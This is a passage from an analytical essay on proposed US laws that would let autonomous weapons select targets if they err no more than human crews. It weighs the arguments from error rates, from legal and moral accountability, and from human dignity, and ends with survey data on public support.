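Flash cards also differ from combat. A real tank may be behind smoke or under a net, and a gunner usually has a commander beside him and some idea of which units are nearby. Stress could make the gunner perform worse than he did on the cards, and the algorithm could get worse too. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, warns that accuracy falls unpredictably when conditions differ from those in the training data, and that the software can still report high confidence when it is wrong.

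Murray repeated the comparison in an interview with Osborn (2024), *Warfare commander says AI will dominate future hyperactive battlefield*, this time putting the algorithms at 99%. He also warned that enemies would try to spoof them and that someone might corrupt their training data.

Wesley and Poynton leave out the different conclusion that Murray drew from his figures. He first made the comparison in April 2021 at a conference on the law of war, which Army Times also covered in *Army commanders must navigate changing rules of war on future complex battlefields* (2021). He stressed that the algorithm only makes a recommendation, and that "the trigger pull is up to that kid behind the cannon." He was willing to let machines shoot down drones and missiles without individual approval, but wanted a human involved in any decision to use lethal force against another person.

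Murray was describing a gunner with software, an option that a comparison between a gunner and an algorithm omits. Keeping the gunner may not take much time. Doug Matty, who directed the Army's AI Task Force, told Breaking Defense that in the Army's work on threat recognition, having a person in the loop was "not a huge time sink". The gunner might trust the software too much and approve whatever it suggests, and then the two together would do no better than the software alone. Still, anyone who proposes to remove the gunner should first test the gunner and the software together.

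The Army has long given powerful weapons to teenagers whom it expects to make some mistakes, so it would be odd to require a machine to make none. The flash cards support this more modest point, but they do not show that the machine makes fewer mistakes than the teenagers do.

### The human role that remains

Wesley and Poynton want to keep weapons under human command even when their error rate is good. Commanders would authorise the mission and the class of target, set the limits, keep the ability to stop the weapon, and remain legally accountable. Wesley and Poynton would require the most direct human review for weapons that operate in populated areas or select people as targets, and would allow more autonomy against clearly defined military equipment in a bounded area. They would prohibit weapons whose actions nobody can predict, audit or reconstruct. They also acknowledge that machines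 can fail on a large scale and in ways that are hard to understand, citing the Patriot air defence batteries that killed three coalition aircrew in 2003.

Their proposal leaves people with a larger role than Slotkin's waiver guarantees. Commanders still exercise judgment, but accurate machines let them do so earlier, before they release the weapon. *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons* also opposes a ban, but it assumes responsible design, suitable control measures and experienced operators who know the law of war. Both articles support autonomy under command better than they support a rule based on error rates alone.

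### What a comparative rule offers a legislator

A legislator might still prefer an error-rate rule because the alternatives are vague. The bill text published by the Office of Senator Coons (2026) would require routine testing to ensure that military AI meets "defined safety, security, and effectiveness parameters", but officials would apparently define those parameters themselves and could set them at whatever level the weapon had already reached. Under a comparative rule, they would need to show that the weapon performs at least as well as a benchmark outside the programme.

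If the law compares machines with humans, Congress also doesn't have to choose a number. A fixed limit of one error in 100 might be far too lenient for identifying warships on an empty sea, and impossible for anyone to meet in a crowded town at night. The human error rate should rise and fall with the difficulty of the task, and the limit would change with that rate.

The rule also places the burden of proof on those who want to use the weapon. Under Slotkin's bill in the U.S. Congress, the defence secretary has no basis for certification if nobody has measured how often human operators err, so the ban should stand. In practice the developer would have to supply much of the evidence. This is an advantage because critics of a new weapon often have to prove that it is dangerous without access to the test data.

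Finally, the rule allows some errors. A law that allowed none would in effect ban every weapon that selects its own targets, and if Congress wants a ban, it can pass one openly. It would also be hard to explain to the victims of a tired crew why the law had barred a machine that made fewer mistakes than the crew.

These advantages depend on a fair human baseline. A department that wants a weapon has an incentive to compare it with badly trained crews or to overcount their errors, since a higher human error rate makes the standard easier for the machine to meet. A comparative rule can also preserve bad practice. If crews on some mission attack the wrong vehicle one time in five, the rule would permit a machine that does the same, even though it might be better to stop flying the mission.

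### Parity or improvement

Slotkin's waiver requires only that machines err no more than humans, while Coons and Reed's "safer and more reliable" exemption requires them to do better than humans. The arguments for the two standards are different.

A parity standard treats humans and machines consistently. If the law accepts a certain risk to civilians from human crews, the same risk from a machine is no worse for the civilians. The machine may also have benefits that an error rate doesn't measure, most importantly fewer soldiers killed. Schmitt argues that humanitarian law protects combatants as well as civilians, and that it would make little sense to outlaw a weapon that keeps soldiers safer without adding to civilian risk. Suppose helicopter crews on a certain mission are often shot down, and a drone could replace them while making exactly as many mistakes. If the law required the drone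 to make fewer mistakes than the crews, the crews would have to keep flying the mission until the drone improved.

Arkin's argument for robots counts against permitting ones that only match human soldiers. He wants robots because they could spare civilians, and a robot that only matched soldiers would spare no more civilians than they do. Its users would still have to justify whatever people lose when a machine chooses the targets, such as a clear answer about who is to blame, and they could not cite a humanitarian gain.

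Demanding improvement also makes practical sense because trial results are uncertain. If a drone and a crew both make 40 mistakes in 1,000 attempts, the drone's true error rate could easily be somewhat higher than the crew's. The drone may also do worse in the field, where enemies try to fool it. Requiring it to do clearly better than the crew in trials leaves room for both problems. It would also offset some of the extra harm if commanders used cheap drones to attack more often than they would have sent crews.

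A rule that machines must be "safer" than humans requires little if any difference counts. A drone that made 39 mistakes to a human crew's 40 would pass, although such a small difference shouldn't give anyone much confidence that the drone was better. Legislators who want a real gain would have to specify its size, for example by requiring half the human error rate. A larger margin would better protect civilians from weapons approved on weak evidence, but it would also delay weapons that might have saved lives.

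The case for parity seems strongest where few civilians are nearby and the machine replaces people in serious danger. It is much weaker for the drone over the road, whose crew is already at a safe distance. Replacing that crew with a machine that errs as often would make neither the crew nor the farmers safer. The air force might still gain speed, lower costs or a drone that keeps working when the enemy jams its radio link. Those military advantages may be large, but they are not the humanitarian benefit that Arkin promised.

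## The case that a low error rate does not make anyone answerable

A drone that attacks the wrong vehicle less often than a trained crew does will still do so sometimes. Critics concerned with accountability want someone to explain each wrongful death and face consequences for it, and they doubt that such a person exists if a machine chose the target.

### Rates and single deaths

An error rate describes a group of attacks as a whole. If a drone goes wrong in 2% of its attacks, we should expect about 20 wrongful attacks in 1,000, but we can't tell from the rate why any of them happened. In one case, smoke may have hidden a car until the last second. In another, a commander may have sent the drone into a town after engineers had tested it only in open country. Each counts as one error in the rate. Investigators would probably blame nobody for the smoke, but they would want to question the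 commander about the decision to use the drone there.

A good record also does not excuse a bad act. A crew that fires on a car out of spite cannot use its record as a defence, even if it has the lowest error rate in the air force.

A single wrongful death also reveals little about a weapon's error rate. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, make this point with the malaria drug Mefloquine. One patient's hallucinations don't show whether the drug causes them more often than it should. The same is true of drones. If errors are independent, a drone with a 2% error rate has about a 64% chance of at least one wrongful attack in its first 50. At 3% the chance is about 78%. A wrongful death is therefore weak evidence that the drone errs more often than officials claimed, and the Pentagon could truthfully tell the victim's relatives that the death was consistent with its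 test results.

### Sparrow's argument

Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University, turned this worry into an argument against using such weapons at all. In *Killer Robots* (2007), he imagines a drone that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms. The drone has not malfunctioned. It has reasons, such as the burden of guarding prisoners, but they don't justify the killing. Sparrow asks who should stand trial for it.

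Sparrow starts from the premise that an army fights justly only if someone can fairly answer for the people it kills, especially civilians. He argues that an army treats people like vermin if nobody accepts responsibility for killing them. Their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. Responsibility also matters in practice, because nobody can prosecute war crimes without identifying the people behind them. Sparrow accepts that every war involves some accidents for which nobody is to blame, but he objects to weapons that typically leave nobody responsible. He thinks this is part of what is wrong with anti-personnel mines.

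He then considers three candidates:

- **The programmers.** They are at fault if they were negligent, but they may not have been. If they warned the buyer that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong target, whoever sends it out anyway takes on the responsibility. A machine that learns may also make choices that its programmers could not predict or control. Sparrow compares them to parents whose children have left home.
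- **The commander.** A commander who fires artillery is responsible for shells that land off target, and Sparrow accepts the same rule for weapons that are merely unpredictable. He thinks the rule becomes unfair once a machine really chooses its own targets, because the commander's orders no longer determine what it does.
- **The machine.** We could punish it only if it could suffer, and in such a way that we would owe it something if it proved innocent. But a machine like that would matter morally as much as a soldier, so sending it to war in a soldier's place would gain nothing.

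Sparrow concludes that using these weapons is unfair either to the people killed, if nobody answers for their deaths, or to an officer, if he has to answer for something beyond his control. He compares the machines to child soldiers, who have enough will of their own to escape full adult control but not enough understanding to be responsible for what they do.

Sparrow's argument relies on a demanding idea of autonomy. The drone he imagines has something like beliefs and desires, and he concedes that the weapons of his day were still comparable to long-range weapons that can go astray. Slotkin's waiver would cover weapons that merely find and attack targets unaided, perhaps with little more than an image classifier. If such a weapon killed a farmer because it mistook a tractor for a rocket launcher, it would not have decided to murder him. By Sparrow's own reasoning, the commander would remain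 responsible for that death, as with a stray shell.

Simpson and Müller reject the argument even for more independent machines. Their example is Joseph Kony's Lord's Resistance Army, which abducted children in central Africa and made them fight. They have no doubt that Kony and his adult lieutenants are responsible for the killings the children carried out. They argue that it is negligent to give a weapon to someone who is not competent to use it, and that negligent people must answer for the results. They apply the same reasoning to people who deploy an unfit machine.

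This argument is persuasive for unfit machines. But a drone that has met the human-parity standard is fit for its task by the test Congress chose, so the decision to use it is much harder to call negligent.

### The obstacles in law

Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015) reaches a conclusion like Sparrow's on legal grounds. A crime normally requires both a forbidden act and a guilty state of mind. A drone can attack civilians, but it can't have a guilty state of mind, and international courts generally try only human beings. The people involved may not have had a guilty state of mind either. The law blog Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) describes the required state of mind as intent, knowledge or recklessness, which is hard to prove when a machine has misread its sensors.

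Commanders can also be guilty of failing to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes if they knew, or had reason to know, about them. This is called command responsibility, and Human Rights Watch finds four obstacles to applying it:

- A subordinate must have committed a crime, which a machine cannot do.
- The commander must have had alarming information. It is unclear whether a mistake by one drone would count as a warning about every drone with the same software.
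- The commander cannot punish a machine and may be unable to stop one that acts in a fraction of a second.
- The commander must have had effective control, which a broken radio link or a software fault could remove.

Human Rights Watch argues that a machine could commit repeated unlawful acts before a warning reached the commander, and no one would be liable for them. A soldier, by contrast, is liable from the first crime, even if the commander knew nothing about it.

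Some of these obstacles arise because Human Rights Watch treats the drone as a kind of soldier. If the drone is just a weapon, prosecutors could charge the commander directly with misusing it. Human Rights Watch finds that this changes little, because a commander who neither intended nor foresaw the deaths would still not be guilty. In *War torts* (2016), the American legal scholar Rebecca Crootof agrees that nobody can be criminally liable for a violation that no human being committed intentionally or recklessly, but she argues that the law should stay that way.

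Victims would not have to prove intent in a civil suit, but they would face other barriers in American courts. According to Human Rights Watch, the US government is immune from suits over its policy choices, probably including its choice of weapons, over combat, and over harm that occurs in a foreign country. A drone strike abroad could fall into all three categories. A weapon's manufacturer is usually immune too if the government approved precise specifications, the weapon met them, and the manufacturer did not hide known dangers. After the USS Vincennes shot down the Iranian airliner, these rules prevented the passengers' heirs from suing the United States and protected the maker of the ship's air-defence weapon. The barriers therefore also apply when humans decide to fire, as the Vincennes crew did.

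Even without immunity, the victims would have to prove that the weapon was defective. If a car's brakes fail, a court can infer that something was wrong with them. A civilian's death doesn't support the same inference, because the law of war permits some incidental civilian deaths and the weapon may have worked as designed. Courts can also weigh a design's risks against its benefits, and a manufacturer could argue that the drone made fewer mistakes than the crew it replaced.

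### A certified drone kills a family

Suppose that Slotkin's bill is law and the defence secretary certifies a drone that picks the wrong target in 2% of its attacks, compared with a documented 3% for trained crews. A squadron commander sends one to patrol a stretch of road for two hours and destroy military trucks. An operator launches it and monitors its position and fuel but does not approve its targets. The drone mistakes a farm truck with a covered load for an army truck and kills the family inside. Everyone has followed the rules, and the figures in the certificate are accurate.

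| | What they knew | How they could have prevented it | What they might face | How the certificate helps them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | The drone was working normally | Hardly at all, without seeing the target | Probably nothing | It gave them reason to trust the drone |
| Commander | About one attack in 50 would go wrong, but not which one | By choosing another weapon, place or time | A war crimes charge, but only if they were reckless or intended the deaths | It is evidence that they were not reckless |
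| Secretary | The overall risk and the evidence behind both rates | By refusing the waiver or demanding a lower rate | Questions from Congress, and perhaps a charge if they knowingly certified false figures | It shows that they met the legal test |
| Developer | Perhaps which kinds of image confused the software | With more training data or a more cautious setting | A civil suit, which immunity would probably defeat | It shows that the government knew the risk and accepted it |

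The certificate would help all of them, though it is not a formal defence for any. By disclosing the 2% error rate, the developer passes responsibility to the people who decide to use the drone, as Sparrow describes. Those people can then point out that, on the best evidence, the drone attacks the wrong people less often than the crew they could lawfully have sent, which makes it difficult to call them reckless for choosing it.

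Each of these people can give an honest account of what they did, but they all knew that a mistake like the one that killed the family would happen to somebody.

The answer changes if someone departs from what the secretary certified. If the commander had sent the drone into a market town after tests on open roads, the certificate would count against him, because it would show that he had gone beyond the evidence. If the developer had concealed failures involving covered loads, it could lose its immunity. And if the drone had already hit three farm trucks that week, sending it out again would look reckless. The certificate therefore protects only people who stay within its limits, provided the limits are specific enough for investigators to tell whether someone exceeded them.

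The operator's position would be worse if they had a video feed, an abort button and four seconds to stop the attack. Investigators might find it easiest to blame the last person who could have prevented the deaths, even though four seconds was too short to study the truck. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and Elish warns that the human nearest to an automated system may similarly take the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent.

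Crootof's *War Torts* (2016), drawing on Elish's work, describes the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, which killed all 228 people on board. The aircraft had stalled, and the pilot should have been able to recover it fairly easily. But the stall alarm stopped when the stall exceeded the alarm's limits and sounded again each time he took the right steps, which suggested that he was doing the wrong thing. Blaming only the pilot would miss much of what went wrong.

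A certificate might make this unfairness more likely. If the Pentagon has declared a machine less prone to error than people, investigators may look for a human mistake first. Intervening is also risky for operators, because if they abort an attack on what turns out to be a real rocket launcher, they will have to explain why they overruled a machine with a better record than their own.

### If a human crew had fired

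Now suppose a crew watching the road through a camera makes the same mistake. If they honestly believed the farm truck was military and were not reckless, they have probably not committed a war crime. The family's relatives would face the same immunity rules if they sued. In a later article with the same main title, *War Torts*, Crootof (2022) describes this accountability gap as built into the law of armed conflict. Nobody is liable for lawful but unintended harm, whether a person or a machine chose the target.

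There seems to be no public count of how often American crews are punished for killing civilians by mistake, so we can't compare a punishment rate with the 3% error rate. Criminal punishment for honest mistakes is probably rare, because the law requires intent or recklessness.

Blame can also be unclear when humans make the decision. People approved the strike on the Iranian school. Kevin Baker, as quoted by Small Wars Journal, blamed both the people who had failed to update a database and those who had built a system fast enough to make that failure lethal. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) cites later reporting that commanders had bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence. If so, identifiable people ignored a danger, but the Pentagon had not publicly completed its investigation when the article appeared.

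Investigators can ask the members of a human crew, but not a drone, what they saw, why they fired and whether anyone raised a doubt. The answers may show that an apparent accident was reckless or deliberate. Even if there was no crime, a commander can reprimand the crew or take it off duty. Human Rights Watch has argued that operators may learn to check their biases, and may have to answer for them, in ways that a machine cannot.

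The difference matters most for deliberate and reckless killings. Of the 30 wrongful attacks human crews make in every 1,000, perhaps two or three would be crimes. Replacing the crews with the drone would prevent 10 wrongful attacks but remove the chance to punish those few offenders. If these were the only considerations, the families on the road would probably prefer the drone, and it seems perverse to keep a more dangerous weapon so that someone can be punished afterwards.

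Accountability may also affect the error rate. Officials who expect no consequences may accept weaker tests or put off fixing a known fault, and a 2% error rate could become 4%. The relatives of people killed by a drone therefore have a practical reason, as well as a moral one, to want someone to answer for the deaths.

### Command and state responsibility

One reply is that existing law already places responsibility on people. Just Security points out that command responsibility, state responsibility and, where it applies, individual criminal responsibility all continue whether or not an army uses AI. This answers the fear that an autonomous weapon creates a legal vacuum. A commander who recklessly releases a drone cannot defend himself by saying that the drone picked the target.

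The reply is much weaker for the certified drone, because none of the people involved was reckless. According to Just Security, accountability will also become harder in practice. One death may result from a combination of bad data, a wrong output and poor supervision, and the Trump administration has cut the resources for investigating civilian harm.

State responsibility doesn't require anyone to find a guilty individual. Human Rights Watch accepts that the country using the weapon could be held responsible relatively easily, and that this might lead it to change its conduct. The family's government would at least know where to direct its complaint. But Human Rights Watch wants personal accountability because it thinks punishing individuals deters others and gives victims recognition that someone wronged them.

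State responsibility also requires showing that the state acted wrongfully, so it does not cover the lawful accidents that Crootof describes. The United States could argue that it made a reasonable mistake with a weapon it had shown to be better than its crews. The certificate could therefore weaken a claim against the state as well as a case against the commander.

### Fair risk instead of blame

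Simpson and Müller accept that autonomous weapons would cause some deaths for which nobody is to blame, but they deny Sparrow's starting premise that this makes the weapons wrong. Engineers already build things that can fail without anyone being to blame. If a bridge with a five-ton limit collapses under a seven-ton truck, the driver is to blame, and if it collapses because the builder put too much sand in the concrete, the builder is. But if a flood expected once in 300 years sweeps away a sound bridge, there may be nobody to blame, because a stronger bridge would have taken resources that could do more good elsewhere.

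Simpson and Müller use "tolerance level" to mean the reliability a system ought to have. An autonomous weapon's tolerance level might allow one attack on a civilian for every 100 on combatants. Engineers would be to blame if they built the weapon below that standard, commanders if they used it outside its set limits, and officials if they failed to regulate it. If everyone did their duty, nobody would be to blame for the civilian deaths that still occurred.

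Foreign civilians never agreed to the risk, while the army that uses the weapon spares its own soldiers. Simpson and Müller answer this difficulty by asking whether the civilians are safer than they would be in a war fought only by people. Their example is a population of 20 million in which each person starts with a one in 500,000 risk of death. It includes a policy from the philosopher James Lenman and another that they add.

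| | Risk to each person | Expected deaths | Is anyone at greater risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 1 in 500,000 for all 20 million | 40 | – |
| Lenman's policy | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, and 1 in 100,000 for 1 million | 11 | Yes, 1 million people |
| Simpson and Müller's policy | No risk for 10 million people, and 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 | No |

Lenman's policy saves many lives by putting one group in greater danger, which seems unfair to that group. Simpson and Müller's policy divides the benefits unequally but makes everyone safer. They argue that autonomous weapons can do the same, since the army's soldiers escape the risk altogether and the civilians face less of it than before.

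Simpson and Müller set two conditions. The weapon must put civilians at less risk than an all-human force would, and the risk must be as low as is technologically feasible. Slotkin's test is weaker because it allows a weapon that only equals human performance, even if a better one was possible. The 2% drone seems to meet the first condition if its error rate reflects the danger to civilians. But suppose engineers could have cut the rate to 1% with another six months of work. The people who approved the drone too early could then be to blame for the family's death under Simpson and Müller's standard, although they complied with the bill.

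This reply answers the claim that every wrongful death needs a culprit. It also moves the main question of accountability to before the weapon is used, when officials decide how many mistakes to accept and whether the weapon meets that standard. Simpson and Müller would require governments to test and license these weapons thoroughly. Foreign civilians would have little reason to trust the self-certification in Slotkin's bill.

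### Crootof's war torts

Crootof expects serious accidents even with careful testing. *War Torts* draws on "normal accident" theory, which holds that complex systems with closely linked parts will eventually fail in ways nobody predicted. The Three Mile Island reactor meltdown and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger happened in industries that took safety seriously, and in war an enemy is also trying to make the system fail.

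Crootof thinks criminal law should be reserved for wilful wrongdoing, so she looks for another way to deal with these accidents. In *War Torts* (2015), an early version of the 2016 article, she proposes a law that creates liability for unintended wrongs. Her model is tort law, the part of civil law that makes people who cause injuries pay the injured. It developed in response to the accidents of the Industrial Revolution. In the farm road case, such a rule could require the United States to pay the family's relatives without proof that the secretary, the commander or the developer was at fault. The certificate would then be no excuse, because liability would not depend on how carefully the decision was made.

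This would meet the relatives' need for compensation. It fits a distinction Simpson and Müller draw in the Mefloquine case, where the company may owe compensation for a side effect without being to blame for selling the drug. They also suggest that the law might hold weapons to a stricter standard than morality does, to give people an incentive to prevent deaths.

Human Rights Watch doubts that many governments would accept a no-fault compensation scheme for these weapons. It also argues that compensation is not accountability, because paying victims neither condemns anyone nor deters future harm. The point about condemnation is hard to deny, since a state can pay without admitting that it wronged anybody. The claim about deterrence seems too strong, because a government that had to pay for every mistaken attack would have some reason to prevent them. The sums might still be too small to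 matter much to a defence budget.

### Accepting responsibility in advance

In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible for every action in a war, but they think a person could volunteer for that role. Under their proposed "blank check" responsibility, someone of sufficiently high standing agrees beforehand to answer for what the machines do. This addresses Sparrow's worry about treating an officer unfairly, because the person would have accepted the burden knowingly.

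The defence secretary, who would have to sign the certification under Slotkin's bill, is the obvious person to hold answerable. Congress could require the secretary to state that they accept responsibility for every wrongful attack under the waiver, and to explain each one in public. That might make a secretary read the test results more carefully before signing. It would be harder to attach a real penalty, since few people would think it just to imprison a secretary for a mistake they could not have foreseen. A secretary who had left office before the attack might also lose little by accepting the blame.

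## The case that people should decide at any error rate

Some critics hold that people should decide whom to kill, however accurate the weapon. They would object to a drone that chose its own targets even if it hit the wrong vehicle only once in 10,000 attacks, a defence secretary accepted the blame for every wrongful attack, and the Pentagon compensated the victims' families.

Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer, took up this view as the United Nations' investigator of unlawful killings. His 2013 *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* to the UN Human Rights Council raised the possibility that robots should not have the power of life and death over people. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2013) quotes him as calling this an "overriding consideration". If it is wrong in principle for a machine to decide to kill, nothing else can justify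 using one, "no matter the level of technical competence".

Heyns (2017) later divided the debate into two questions, "can they do it?" and "should they do it?" An error rate helps answer the first, which is about whether a weapon can follow the law of war. It helps with the second only if we already think a good enough result makes the decision acceptable, which these critics deny.

### Human dignity

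Heyns argues that letting machines decide to kill people may violate the victims' right to dignity. As *Algorithmic Aversion?* (Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka, 2023) summarises the argument, an algorithm treats its victims as data points, and they cannot appeal to its humanity because it has none. Human Rights Watch adds that because a machine is not alive, it cannot understand or respect the value of a life.

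An artillery shell doesn't understand the value of a life any more than a drone does. Gunners fire at map references miles away and kill people they never see, who can't appeal to them. Critics can answer that a person chose to hit that place at that moment, whereas the drone applies a description, such as "man carrying a rifle", to whoever it finds. The difference is real, but a commander chose the drone's description, patrol area and hours. The more these instructions settle in advance, the more the drone resembles a shell with a long flight time, and the harder it is to argue that a machine made the decision.

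Mines are a closer comparison because they kill whoever sets them off. It helps critics of autonomous weapons at least as much as supporters, since most countries have banned anti-personnel mines. But those countries acted mainly because mines go on killing civilians long after a war ends. A mine that reliably killed only soldiers might have met much less opposition.

Another reply is that it may not matter to the victim whether a human or a machine does the killing. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka trace this reply to the philosopher Dieter Birnbacher and to Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official. But a procedure can wrong someone without making the outcome worse. If a court convicted defendants by formula and no judge read their cases, a guilty defendant could reasonably complain, even if the formula was more accurate than judges. However, the law already allows an army to kill enemy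 soldiers without examining their individual cases, so it is unclear whether they have a right to the hearing that a machine would deny them.

The idea of dignity is also vague, and Sharkey (2018) discusses several accounts of it. Chengeta, in *Dignity, Ubuntu, Humanity and autonomous weapon systems (AWS) debate*, draws on ubuntu, an African philosophy of shared humanity, and notes that some scholars would exclude "humanity" from the debate because nobody has defined it well enough. Vagueness alone seems a weak reason to exclude it, since the law of war forbids "excessive" civilian harm and nobody has defined that precisely either.

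The International Committee of the Red Cross took a narrower position in 2021, recommending that governments ban autonomous weapons that target people, ban those whose effects users cannot sufficiently predict, and restrict the rest. An army could not use a drone that targets riflemen, whatever its error rate, but it might be able to use one that targets military trucks, within limits on the place, time and kind of target. Slotkin's waiver, by contrast, applies the same error test to both drones.

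The Red Cross's distinction between targeting objects and targeting people is easier to apply than a general appeal to dignity, but dignity does not fully explain it. Whether the target is an army truck with a driver inside or the rifleman walking beside it, a machine selects the target and a person dies. One explanation for treating the two cases differently is that software can recognise a truck by its shape, while software that targets people has to detect whether they are wounded or trying to surrender. That is a good reason for caution now, but it is partly about mistakes, so it would weaken as the software improved.

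### Deliberating over a particular life

In *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2012), Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology, argues that people have a duty not to give a machine the authority to use lethal force unless a human has judged that use of force legitimate. As Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka describe this line of argument, a decision made without deliberation is unethical whatever its result. Heyns took a similar view when he presented his 2013 report, saying that taking any human life deserves "as a minimum some deliberation" and that "war without reflection is mechanical slaughter" (UN News, *UN human rights expert urges global pause in creation of robots*).

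If this duty required someone to think about each person killed, much of ordinary warfare would violate it. Gunners shelling a trench don't consider each soldier in it, and an infantryman who returns fire in an ambush may not deliberate at all. If it is enough for a commander to consider the attack as a whole, the duty permits artillery, but it may also permit a drone whose commander has thought carefully about the road, the likely targets and the civilians nearby. Asaro's argument needs a standard between these two that excludes the drone but still permits artillery.

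One possible requirement is that a person be able to reconsider until shortly before the attack. Suppose a soldier sees an enemy fighter dragging a wounded friend off the road. The fighter has not surrendered, so the law allows the soldier to shoot him, but the soldier decides not to. A gunner several miles away could not have shown this mercy. But the gunner's shell lands within minutes of the decision to fire, while a drone may attack hours after its commander last thought about the road.

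A soldier who spared an enemy fighter out of mercy would have a higher error rate, because a target recognition trial would count his failure to attack a genuine target as a false negative. A drone that performed better on this measure might kill people whom human soldiers would have let go. Discretion also allows soldiers to do worse than the law permits, and the Surgeon General's survey of troops in Iraq, which Arkin cites, suggests that some do. Armies have little reason to record acts of mercy, so it is hard to know whether human discretion prevents more deaths than it causes.

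### Acting for the right reasons

In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015), Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser doubt that a machine could choose exactly the targets a conscientious soldier would, because they think moral judgment can't be reduced to a list of rules. They then argue that even a machine that always made the right choice could not make it for the right reasons. A good soldier attacks a truck because it is carrying shells to the front and destroying it will help end a just war, while a drone attacks the truck because its image matches that of a target.

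One objection is that people often kill for bad reasons. A soldier may shoot a lawful target because he hates the enemy's ethnic group or wants revenge for a friend, and a drone with no reasons at all might seem better than such a soldier. This does not refute the argument, because Purves, Jenkins and Strawser can agree that the hateful soldier's act is also morally defective. If a hateful soldier and a conscientious one would hit the same targets, most of us would probably still rather send the conscientious one, which suggests that we care about reasons as well as results.

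We care about results too, though. If the hateful soldier would kill three civilians on a mission and the conscientious one would kill ten, sending the conscientious one would be hard to defend. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser conclude only that a machine's decisions would be deficient in at least one respect. That is a reason against autonomous weapons, but other reasons might outweigh it, so it does not show on its own that people must decide at any error rate.

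Heller (2023) disputes nearly all critiques of this kind in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, because they object to the machines for not being human. According to one critique he describes, whoever decides to kill must suffer psychologically and risk being killed. This requirement would rule out most drone crews, who risk very little, and soldiers who feel nothing when they shoot.

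### The lives a more accurate weapon might save

The most serious objection to all three arguments is that acting on them could kill people. If trained crews make mistakes in 3% of their attacks and a drone in 0.1%, an air force that insists on crews would carry out about 29 more wrongful attacks in every 1,000. The families in those vehicles have dignity too, and their claim not to be killed by mistake seems at least as strong as an enemy soldier's claim to be killed by a person rather than a program.

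Woods (2022) regards this kind of choice as a common bias. He cites a large body of research suggesting that people routinely prefer humans to machines that perform better, including on the roads, in hospitals and in the military. He thinks it would be a mistake to reject self-driving cars because of one fatal accident, and the same reasoning would apply to rejecting a drone because it once destroyed a farm truck.

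A critic could insist that people make the decision to kill even if more people would die as a result. Many people think that governments should never torture prisoners, even if torture would sometimes save lives, and the critic could say that letting machines decide to kill is wrong in the same way. But torture is a deliberate wrong against a particular person, while an autonomous drone would mostly attack soldiers whom the army may lawfully kill anyway. A critic who makes this comparison therefore assumes much of what they have to prove. A more moderate critic could consider human decision very important but let machines decide only if that would save many more lives. This position seems more plausible, but anyone who takes it gives up the claim that no error rate would be low enough.

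Critics can also argue that the crew could use the same software, like Murray's gunner, so the choice is not between an accurate machine and an unaided crew. Requiring a person to decide most clearly loses lives when there is no time for a person to check, or when the enemy has jammed the radio link.

### Slotkin's summary and the waiver

The Office of Senator Slotkin used language much like Heyns's when it reserved some decisions for people "regardless of the merits" of AI. Its summary of the AI Guardrails Act calls these decisions "too risky and too consequential for machines to decide." A waiver that depends on a low error rate does not fit that principle as written.

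The bill is more consistent on nuclear weapons. Slotkin's office wants only the president to decide whether to launch them, and the defence secretary cannot waive the bill's nuclear ban. The drafters could have made the ban on autonomous weapons equally firm, but they chose to let the secretary waive it.

Slotkin's office may have meant something weaker than Heyns did. According to the summary, the ban on autonomous weapons ensures that humans dictate the "left and right parameters" of lethal force. If people only have to set those limits, a drone could choose its own targets within them without violating the principle. But such a drone might already meet the bill's requirement for appropriate human judgment and need no waiver, so the weaker principle does not explain why the bill includes a waiver.

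The waiver conflicts with the view that people should decide at any error rate. It still fits the view that human judgment matters a great deal, because the bill also requires extraordinary circumstances.

### How accuracy changes public support

Opponents of autonomous weapons often cite public opinion. Stop Killer Robots' *Opposition to killer robots remains strong* reports a December 2020 Ipsos poll that the campaign commissioned. Across 28 countries, 62% of respondents opposed using the weapons and 21% supported it. About 66% of the opponents thought that delegating lethal decisions to machines would "cross a moral line", and 42% worried about technical malfunctions. These answers suggest that most opponents would object even to an accurate machine, but the poll did not ask them to choose between an accurate machine and a less accurate human.

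In June 2022, Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka asked 999 American adults to make this choice. They recruited participants through Prolific, an online platform, with quotas for gender and party. Participants read that the United States had joined a UN-mandated force fighting Boko Haram, an insurgent group in Nigeria, and that the force had learned of a suspected training camp in a village. The commander could send a drone whose remote pilot would choose the targets, or one whose computer program would choose them. Either drone would keep the UN's troops out of danger, and either might mistake civilians for insurgents.

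The researchers randomly divided the participants into five groups. One group received no figures. The other four read each drone's percentage risk of misidentifying civilians, presented as data from earlier operations. The researchers kept these percentages conservative so that the strike would not seem indiscriminate, and based them partly on data suggesting that about one in eight people killed in American drone strikes was a civilian. All participants then had to choose a drone.

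| What participants read about the risk to civilians | Share who chose the autonomous drone |
|---|---|
| No figures | 7% |
| The same for both drones | About 13% |
| Modestly higher for the piloted drone | About 61% |
| Much higher for the piloted drone | About 66% |

The study reports the 7% figure, and the other shares are estimates calculated from its odds ratios. The odds of choosing the autonomous drone were about ten times as high when it had a modest advantage as when the risks were equal. A larger advantage made little more difference, and the increase from 61% to 66% could easily be chance. The increase from 7% to 13% is also uncertain, because it was no longer statistically significant when the researchers excluded participants who could not recall the risk figure correctly.

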